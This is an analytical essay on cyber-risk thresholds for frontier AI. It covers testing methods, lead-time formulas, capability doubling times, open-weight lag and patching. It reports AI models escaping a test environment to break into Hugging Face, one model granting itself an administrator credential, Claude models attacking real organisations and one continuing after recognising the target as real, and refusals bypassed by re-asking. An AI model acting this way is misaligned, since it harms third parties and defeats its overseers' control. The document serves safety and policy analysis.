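1. They assembled a set of typical attacks, such as phishing and ransomware, using records of real intrusions and more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
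2. They looked for bottlenecks, meaning the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise. For this they used data on past attacks and asked experts to estimate relative costs.
3. They chose or designed tests for those stages. Useful measures include how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, and whether it can repeat the task against many targets.
4. They proposed combining the results into a score for how much the model reduces the cost of an attack.

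Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find and exploit a flaw and $2,000 to write fraudulent emails. A model that found and exploited the flaw for almost nothing would cut the total by about 60%, while one that wrote perfect emails would save at most 2%. An average of the two skill scores would hide this difference. Even with the most expensive stage nearly free, the attack would still cost about $40,000. To reduce the cost tenfold, as Google DeepMind's cyber uplift level required at the time, the model would have to take over several stages.

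Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI mostly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that evaluators paid a lot of attention to exploiting flaws but too little to reconnaissance, avoiding detection, and keeping access to a compromised machine.

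The method is a better guide to assisted attacks than a count of completed ranges, but its cost estimates depend partly on judgement and will change. If AI makes exploits cheap, attackers may switch to methods that were once too expensive, and a set of typical attacks drawn from past records would include few of those methods. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore propose updating the set continually.

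Average costs are also a poor measure of how much a model helps a gang that cannot otherwise get an exploit, because a model that supplies one makes the gang's attack possible rather than just cheaper.

### Ruling danger out

Component tests are most useful when a model fails them, because a model that lacks a skill an attack requires cannot carry out that attack alone. Passing a test does not show that the model can carry out the attack, since it may lack another required skill.

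Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this reasoning in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They showed how a developer could argue that a model was too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. The developer would first identify the "easiest" ways the model could contribute to serious harm, meaning those that require the least skill. One example is helping someone with technical training but no security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. If the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

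Next, the developer would choose tasks that stand in for the necessary skills, such as capture-the-flag tasks for finding flaws, and give evidence that they are good substitutes. It would test the model alone and, depending on the threat, with human help. The results would have to show that the model does not raise a person to the level of a more skilled class of attacker. The developer would also list "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong.

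One possible defeater is that the skill was not necessary. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of a browser component in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. Yet it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. A developer that had treated browser exploits as necessary for taking over a company network would have wrongly ruled out the danger. This is why the template starts with the easiest attacks.

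This argument is harder to make when a person works with the model. Suppose an attack requires five skills. To rule out an attack by the model alone, the developer only needs to find one skill that the model lacks. But a human attacker may already have that skill and need help with another. If there are five kinds of attacker, each lacking a different skill, the developer would have to show that the model is weak at all five. This may be why the template includes experiments in which people use the model.

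A model can also fail a test because it was given too few attempts. If it fails a cyber range ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, but an attacker who used it for 50 independent attempts would probably succeed at least once. To rule out a 5% success rate at the same confidence level, a developer would need about 59 failures in a row.

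Ruling danger out in this way becomes harder as models improve. In its May 2026 results, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six of its longest single-skill tasks on every attempt, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. To rule out danger from a model this strong, a developer would need to find another necessary skill that it still lacks. The most promising candidate is avoiding detection by active defenders.

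## Whether serious harm has come before full autonomy

The case against autonomy triggers rests on the claim that a person working with a model can do serious harm before the model can do the same thing alone. Since 2025, AI companies have described real attacks in enough detail to test this claim. The test depends on what people did in each attack, how the developer had classified the model, and how much damage followed.

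### Attacks that people directed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before the AI exploited a flaw, used stolen passwords to go further into a network, or took data out. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Operators also had to check the results, because some of the passwords the AI reported did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins and did not estimate their cost. The model had no formal cyber rating because Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

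Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos-class models. The models Anthropic had released by April 2026 had no formal cyber rating.

| Attacker | What people did | Reported damage |
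|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state hackers | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated workflows | Over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency; email from at least eight organisations; software for a drone's vision system |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion | Set general goals; in one operation AI agents did nearly all the work | Over a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records; in another theft, data from about 200 organisations |
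| A Russian-speaking attacker seeking money | Set the scope for each target; some agents then worked unsupervised | About 26 gigabytes from one company, for which the attacker sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Developed tools, reviewed results and took part in break-ins | Student data from an education company; citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency |
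| A French-speaking hacktivist working alone, spring 2026 | Managed a team of AI agents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including party donor and member records |

Anthropic concluded that autonomy and harm are "separate axes". More autonomy made attacks faster, cheaper and larger, but in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step. This is good evidence that thresholds based on full autonomy can trigger too late, because they would not have covered those cases.

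It is less clear how much the AI added to the damage. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and Anthropic's evidence about the Russian group fits public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, an established espionage group. Both might have stolen much of the same data without Claude, though probably more slowly. The hacktivist is a better example of uplift, because one person ran a kind of campaign that Anthropic believes would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic did not measure this against a comparison group, so it is an informed judgement.

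The cases also raise some doubt about triggers based on finding or exploiting flaws. Most of the attackers got in by familiar means such as stolen passwords, fraudulent messages and unpatched devices. Anthropic thinks AI adds more risk by speeding up the whole attack than by producing exploits. A trigger based on zero-day skill could therefore have remained unmet during these attacks. But the hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw against at least four websites, and the Chinese-speaking group found several unknown flaws in a major security product.

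In May 2026 Google reported a case that depended much more on a single component skill. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), this was the first confirmed case of its kind. The criminals planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, but their own mistakes probably stopped it from working, and Google told the software's maker about the flaw. AI supplied a scarce skill, but people still had to carry out the other steps. Assisted attacks can therefore fail through human error as well as model error, which gives defenders some protection they would lose against a fully capable autonomous system.

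### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' part in the break-in on 21 July. OpenAI staff had set the models hacking tasks, but nobody directed them to break into Hugging Face.

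According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's products or customer data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's August summary does not estimate the cost.

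Two models took part in the incident. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but an internal research model that it never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI gave no rating for the research model in its first disclosure or its August summary. On 7 August it said it had assessed its previous models as High rather than Critical, but it named only GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model had not been designated Critical at the time of the incident. It is unclear whether OpenAI had formally rated the research model High or had not rated it at all.

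Some critics think the research model should have been rated Critical. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits. But he noted that Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones in this incident might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models met the Critical standard.

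On this reading, models did real harm before OpenAI's strictest safeguards were triggered. Opponents of autonomy triggers usually expect harm in which a person supplies the steps that a model lacks, but these models broke into another company without that help. Either Critical required more autonomy than this, or OpenAI had not yet recognised that the models met it. The incident is therefore weak evidence that harm comes before autonomy, but much better evidence that autonomous models can do harm before a developer's autonomy threshold triggers safeguards.

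Testing agents one at a time could have contributed to such a delay. OpenAI says its agents achieved far more by cooperating than any one of them might have alone. A developer that tests agents separately could therefore place a model below a threshold that a group of its copies would exceed.

OpenAI's findings also support a different reading, in which the level was adequate but the safeguards were missing. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals so it could measure their full ability, and it had not applied the protections it uses for customers. It later tested those protections on the incident and believes they would have prevented it. It also found that models were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in a similar test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If this is right, customers using GPT-5.6 Sol could not easily have caused the same incident,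 and the High safeguards worked where OpenAI applied them.

OpenAI made these findings about its own safeguards after the event. It also says that monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is about the monitoring system in use in August, which may have been better than the one available in July. But OpenAI already had reasoning monitors in July and did not run them on these tests, which was at least part of the failure.

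High did not clearly require that coverage, because its protection against a model's own misbehaviour applies to large-scale internal use, and a test may not count as such use. In February, critics complained that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without this protection. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Johnson argues that the models in the July incident plainly had it, since they reportedly worked alone for days.

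A gap in the safeguards for High seems to explain the incident better than a Critical threshold set too high. After the incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning runs that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates Sol only High, so it in effect moved a safeguard down from Critical, the level at which its framework had required protection throughout development.

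Lowering the Critical threshold might have triggered the same safeguard, but only if OpenAI had already known how capable the research model was. The break-in happened during a test meant to measure that. A safeguard that depends on a test result comes too late for the first dangerous test, so a developer needs a rule that applies before testing, based on a forecast or a similar model's rating.

An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the company had not understood the wider significance when it restarted its cybersecurity tests in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, created an administrator credential for itself in a separate test. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A lower threshold would have helped little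 if the people who saw such behaviour did not report it.

### Accidents in other companies' tests

The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of the 141,006 test runs examined, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, the test machines had internet access, although the models had been told they had none. People set the exercises but did not choose the real targets.

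The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In the most serious one, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after it identified the target company as real, whereas the research model stopped once it identified its own target as real. Anthropic does not mention a formal cyber rating for any of the three models, but says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks.

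Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system. Yet Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. A model can therefore fail a demanding test of complete attacks and still get into a real organisation unaided. Basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords were enough in the three incidents Anthropic described in July, so a threshold of "end-to-end autonomy" means little unless it also specifies how well protected the target is.

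Other developers and testers have reported similar events. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) mentions a Meta model in development that hacked an outside system after a testing company's mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation would not have solved the problem.

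### How the damage compares with severe harm

No published case comes close to what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts as severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The highest sum in Anthropic's cyber cases is the $2.5 million that one attacker hoped to get. The Hugging Face incident and the accidents at Anthropic exposed data and credentials, but none of the companies reported deaths or large financial losses.

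| Case | Did people direct the attack? | Comparison with severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes, at key decisions | A handful of break-ins; no cost reported |
| Misuse of Claude, December 2025 to August 2026 | Yes, to varying degrees | Large data thefts; no severe harm reported |
| AI-built zero-day exploit, reported May 2026 | Yes | Probably not used successfully |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Limited private data taken; far below severe harm |
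| Anthropic test accidents, disclosed July 2026 | No | At worst, credentials and access to several hundred rows of data; far below severe harm |

OpenAI's legal framework sets a lower threshold of $1 billion, but some thefts are harder to judge against it because Anthropic reports stolen records rather than losses. If each stolen record cost $50 in fraud, repairs and compensation (an invented figure), 20 million records would cost $1 billion. The ShinyHunters affiliates got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic does not say how many they took. An assisted attack may therefore have come near the lower threshold. At the same cost per record, $200 billion of damage would require four billion records.

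Financial loss is also a poor measure of espionage. The Russian group stole technology from companies that supply military drones, and that theft could affect the war in Ukraine. But any resulting deaths or financial losses would be hard to trace back to the theft, so it may never count towards either bar, even if the harm is serious.

The public record therefore supports the claim that some harm comes before full autonomy. The 2025 espionage campaign is the clearest example, because Irregular found that models of that period could not carry out a full intrusion alone. The record does not support the same claim about severe harm, because no company had described an attack on that scale in these accounts by the time OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026.

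About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High classification in cybersecurity and its first Critical one. The absence of a severe attack in that time does not show that severe harm was impossible. If the chance of a severe attack had been 1% a month, there would have been a 93% chance of seeing none, and even at 10% a month, there would have been a 48% chance. Seven months without an attack rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only a monthly chance above about 35%. A far smaller risk could still justify strong safeguards.

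OpenAI also had its High safeguards in place for released models during those months. The safeguards may have prevented attacks, so the record is not a fair test of relying on an autonomy trigger alone.

The espionage campaign offers some evidence about why assisted attacks have fallen well short of severe harm. Anthropic's two worked examples, a break-in and a database theft, required between seven and 30 minutes of human attention in total. At that rate, a group with 1,000 hours a month could supervise 2,000 to about 8,600 attacks. The real number was lower, because the examples leave out preparation and much of the time spent on failures. But Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successes among about 30 targets, so a shortage of human attention probably was not the attackers' main constraint. Unreliable results and Anthropic's bans on their accounts are more likely causes, and better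 models could remove the unreliability without becoming fully autonomous.

Some harm may also be missing from the record. Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they usually cannot see what people do with downloaded models. Anthropic selected its most notable cases for the September report. It has separately analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of victims' losses.

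An attack that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be hard to miss, though investigators might not discover that the attackers had used AI. A billion-dollar loss in which AI played a hidden part could escape notice much more easily. For each large attack, insurers and police could record whether the attackers used a model, which steps it carried out and what the victims lost.

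## How much lead time a trigger must give

People have already done some harm with models that fell short of full autonomy, so a trigger set at full autonomy would have come too late for those attacks. A trigger must give developers and defenders at least as much warning as they need to prepare.

The preparation has four parts:

Required lead time = gap between tests + time to interpret the results + time to build and check safeguards + time defenders need to patch

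The lead time must cover the gap between tests, because a model could pass the trigger the day after a test. Google DeepMind's published cyber results for new Gemini models have been two to three months apart. Experts then have to interpret the scores, after which the developer has to build safeguards and have people attack them to check that they hold. OpenAI took several weeks to strengthen its protections for Astra, building on its existing High safeguards. A developer starting from nothing would probably need longer. The lead time must also include patching when the danger comes from flaws that a model can find in software people already use.

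Suppose the gap between tests is three months, interpreting the results takes one, building safeguards takes three and patching takes two. The required lead time is then nine months. If defenders can patch while the developer builds its safeguards, only the longer of those two tasks counts, and the total falls to seven months. But defenders can start that early only if someone tells them about the flaws or gives them the model.

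### How much warning a trigger gives

Estimating how much warning a trigger gives requires a scale on which AI progress is fairly regular. The most widely used is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model can complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

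Suppose the time horizon of the best models doubles every D months. The trigger is at a task length of T hours, and serious harm becomes possible at S hours. A model line that reaches the trigger today will have a horizon of T × 2^(t/D) after t months. Setting that equal to S and solving for t gives:

Available warning = D × log₂(S / T)

The logarithm is the number of doublings from the trigger's task length to the dangerous one. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A trigger at a quarter of the dangerous task length is two doublings away, so it gives about 7.2 months of warning, and a trigger at half gives about 3.6. In the invented example, the quarter-length trigger would be almost two months late if patching had to wait for the safeguards, and just in time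 if the two could happen in parallel.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the doubling time since 2019 had been about seven months. At that pace, a trigger set at a quarter of the dangerous length gives 14 months of warning. A developer that set that trigger then and hasn't changed it has lost almost half of its warning, because the doubling time is now shorter. To get 14 months at the current pace, it would have to lower the trigger to about a fifteenth of the dangerous length.

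A developer can also run the calculation backwards. If it needs R months, the trigger should be no higher than:

T = S × 2^(−R/D)

AISI thinks an expert would need 20 hours to complete its simulated attack on a corporate network. If AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of that length, a developer that needs nine months of lead time should set its trigger at about 3.5 hours if the task length AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, or about 8 hours if it doubles every seven months.

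The formula can also show how late an autonomy trigger can be. Suppose the trigger fires when a model can do a 20-hour attack alone, but a person working with a model can do serious harm once the model can handle 10-hour tasks. S is now smaller than T, the logarithm is −1, and the warning is −3.6 months, which means the trigger fires 3.6 months after the harm became possible. The developer has not yet begun to prepare. If assisted harm became possible at 18 hours, the trigger would be only about two weeks late. The argument over autonomy triggers therefore depends heavily on how much human help lowers the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and nobody has measured this.

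Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity gave the example of a margin that puts the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert. If "halfway" meant half the task length, this threshold would give one doubling time of warning, which is now less than four months.

### The pace on hacking tasks

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, and hacking ability might grow at a different rate. AISI has measured that rate directly, using self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for progress since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start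 of a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive hacking with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

| Doubling time | What it measures | Trigger at half the dangerous length | At a quarter | At an eighth |
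|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Mostly software, Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 4.7 months | Hacking, AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 14.1 months |
| 5.7 months | Hacking since 2024, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 11.4 months | 17.1 months |
| 7 months | Mostly software, METR, March 2025 | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
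| 8 months | Hacking, AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |

The hacking figures are older than METR's latest one, so the table doesn't show that hacking ability grows more slowly. AISI compared the two over the same period and got similar figures, 4.2 months for software and 4.7 for hacking. It seems safer to plan on something near METR's latest figure until someone publishes a newer one for hacking.

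It may be hard to measure how close a model is to being able to cause serious harm. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so its tasks are too short to measure this if serious harm begins at 20-hour tasks. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without the limit the best models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

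The doubling time is the more reliable part of the formula. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous blog post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalyzes METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would change a 7.2-month warning by at most about three weeks.

A model's position on the scale is much less certain. In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Its intervals have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A developer that measures a model at half its true horizon is off by one doubling and loses 3.6 months of warning, which is all the warning a half-level trigger gives.

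Some of this error cancels out. If the human times are all too long by the same proportion, and the developer measures both the trigger and the dangerous level on the same tasks, the ratio between them is still correct. The error remains if the developer takes the dangerous level from another source, such as the length of a real attack.

Equal proportional increases in task length are also not always equally hard for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The formula would overstate the warning time if the trigger were set at five minutes and danger began at 20. It works better above half an hour, where any cyber trigger for current models would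 be.

Weak elicitation can shorten the lead time further. When the Lyptus study gave one model a larger token budget, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the pace the study found. If a developer tested with the smaller budget and an attacker used the larger one, a quarter-level trigger would give little more than one month of warning instead of eleven.

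Progress is also less smooth than the formula assumes. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. One release with a jump that size would use up nearly all of the 7.2 months of lead time from a quarter-level trigger. Results on whole attacks can change even more abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted route in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A developer that waited for a first partial success on this range would have had no warning, because no model's results fell between those two extremes.

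A developer should therefore treat the formula's result as an average. If it needs nine months of lead time and wants protection against a seven-month jump, it should plan for 16 months. At the current pace, that means setting the trigger below a twentieth of the dangerous length.

### How buffers have entered policy

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework included a specific buffer. In May 2024 the company said it was aiming to retest its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is a single figure that combines computing power with model size, the amount of data and algorithmic improvements. The company planned to choose warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before it came within one such interval of a Critical Capability Level.

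This buffer covered only the gap between tests, not the time needed to prepare safeguards. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, so an alert at 56% of the dangerous level would have been enough. Under the framework, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add measures such as more precise tests, so that no model reached the dangerous level without adequate security.

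A developer that is willing to stop needs much less lead time to prepare its own safeguards. But stopping does not give defenders time to patch, because other developers carry on. Stopping also becomes expensive when competitors are close behind, so a company that doubts it would stop should have more lead time.

Computing power is an awkward basis for timing tests. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take about nine months, and at the current pace task length would also grow about sixfold in that time. The three-month rule for fine-tuning would probably have required an earlier test. It was the more useful of the two rules because a model can improve a good deal between releases, as AISI found when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview.

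In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google DeepMind ties full assessments to releases but says it "may" test more often or move its alert thresholds if models improve too quickly for the buffer. This flexibility is sensible because doubling times have roughly halved since early 2025, and any fixed number would now be wrong. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

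But the clause uses the word "may" and doesn't specify how many months the buffer should last. An outsider cannot tell whether Google DeepMind adjusted its buffer when progress sped up, or whether it should have. The company could fix this by publishing its target lead time and the doubling time it assumes, and updating both whenever it reports on a new model.

European rules partly address this. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the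 highest risk tier their models have already reached. They can give a range or probabilities, and must explain their assumptions.

Together, these requirements provide most of what the formula needs. The forecast of when a model will reach the next tier estimates the available warning, and the list of uncertainties covers the main reasons that estimate could be wrong. But the Code does not set a minimum number of months or require the forecast to be longer than the time the developer needs. A company could comply by forecasting that it will reach the next tier in three months and explaining its reasons well, even if its safeguards will take six months to put in place.

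OpenAI's public summary of the framework it uses to comply with the Code refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example of rating models as a precaution. This practice protects against measurement error and makes a trigger fire somewhat earlier. How much earlier depends on how uncertain the tests are, so a company with very precise tests would get almost no lead time from it.

### The lag of open-weight models

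The warning time discussed so far ends when the best models become dangerous. Most of these models are closed, meaning that customers can reach them only through the developer's servers. A developer can make a closed model harder to misuse by restricting it, but this helps only until an equally capable open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

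AISI's range is wide because the lag depends on the skill. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on single hacking tasks, but on simulated whole attacks got only about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few of these simulations. If the pattern is real, individual hacking skills reach the public sooner than end-to-end autonomy does. An attacker who can supply the missing planning would then get help from open-weight models months before those models could attack alone.

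Completion rates still differ a lot. Kimi K3 completed AISI's corporate network attack only once in ten attempts. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times, and the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

The lag might also shrink. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on general ability and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. His figures come from different tests, so they don't show that Barry's estimate is out of date, but they are a reason not to count on a six-month lag.

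The lag between closed and open-weight models adds to the warning time for defenders. If a quarter-level trigger fires for a closed model today, the best closed models become dangerous in 7.2 months and open-weight ones perhaps six and a half months later. That gives defenders nearly 14 months before the skill is freely available, provided closed models stay restricted and someone acts on the trigger immediately. If the trigger doesn't fire until the closed model is already dangerous, defenders have only those six and a half months.

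Developers of open-weight models need the most lead time. They cannot withdraw a model after release, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Patching therefore has to be largely finished before these developers release a model, and a trigger that leaves time only to build safeguards would not be enough.

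### How long patching takes

Patching is the part of the required lead time that developers control least. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The model had found most of them recently, so the figure measures the backlog rather than the typical repair time. But it shows that finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them.

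Someone has to report each flaw, the software's maintainers have to write and test a fix, and users have to install it. This work has no single completion date. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. About 8% are left after 7.2 months, and getting down to 1% takes over 13 months. If each halving takes four months, 29% are left after 7.2 months. A developer that includes patching in its lead time should therefore say what share of the flaws it wants fixed. For the most important systems, that share would have to be close to 100%.

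Repairs also take longer when flaws arrive faster than people can fix them. If a team can fix 100 flaws a month and receives 150, it has a backlog of 300 after six months, which is three months of work. Something like this may have happened in autumn 2026. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October" and cites a report that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert thought the strain looked like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. That may be right, but a trigger that sets off a large search for flaws will lengthen the patching time it was meant to allow for, unless the extra staff arrive as well.

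Fixes can even help attackers before they help users, because open-source projects often publish the code of a fix before they ship the update that contains it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So a defender with a fix under way is not yet safe, and may for a while be in more danger. Software makers could reduce this risk by shortening the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it.

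Attackers were already fast. CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Google's security firm Mandiant that put the median time to exploit a flaw at about minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically began using the flaw a week before a patch existed. The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Defenders also have less time to react after a break-in. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before intruders hand their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders can avoid both problems by finding and fixing flaws before attackers know of them, but to do that they need early access to the model.

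### What a longer buffer costs

These are all reasons for an early trigger, but its drawback is that it fires for more models that are not dangerous. If a developer releases a new leading model every two months, the formula implies that a trigger giving 7.2 months of warning will fire for three or four models before the first dangerous one, and a trigger giving 16 months will fire for eight.

The number of harmless models a trigger flags depends on the months of warning it gives and the rate of releases. The doubling time matters only because it determines which trigger level gives that much warning. When progress is slow, a quarter-level trigger gives 14 months of warning and flags seven harmless models, so a developer that needs only nine months could raise the trigger and avoid flagging two or three of them. This is the best argument for letting developers raise their alert thresholds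 as well as lower them.

Whether more warning is worth it depends on how much a false alarm costs. With a release every two months, each extra month of warning adds half a false alarm on average, or $50 million if a false alarm costs $100 million. If a late trigger would lead to $2 billion of expected harm, an extra month is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of being late by more than 2.5 percentage points. The first few months of a buffer would easily do so, because without them the trigger is almost certain to be late. The sixteenth month might not, since it helps only after an unusually large jump.

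An early alarm is easier to justify if it obliges the developer to prepare but doesn't yet restrict anyone. Building a safeguard before a model needs it takes some engineers' time, but the developer can reuse it for the next model. If that brought the cost of a false alarm down to $10 million, an extra month of warning would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of being late by only a quarter of a percentage point. However, the developer would have to start building the safeguard when the alarm was triggered. If it only ran more tests, it would use up the warning time without shortening the preparation that remained.

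Developers can also reduce the lead time they need. Testing every month instead of every three months saves two months. If releases come every two months, that means one fewer false alarm for the same protection. Preparing safeguards in advance might save another three months. Patching is harder to speed up because it depends on thousands of organisations that have no part in the developer's plans and may not know that a trigger has fired.

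## The first model to reach OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold

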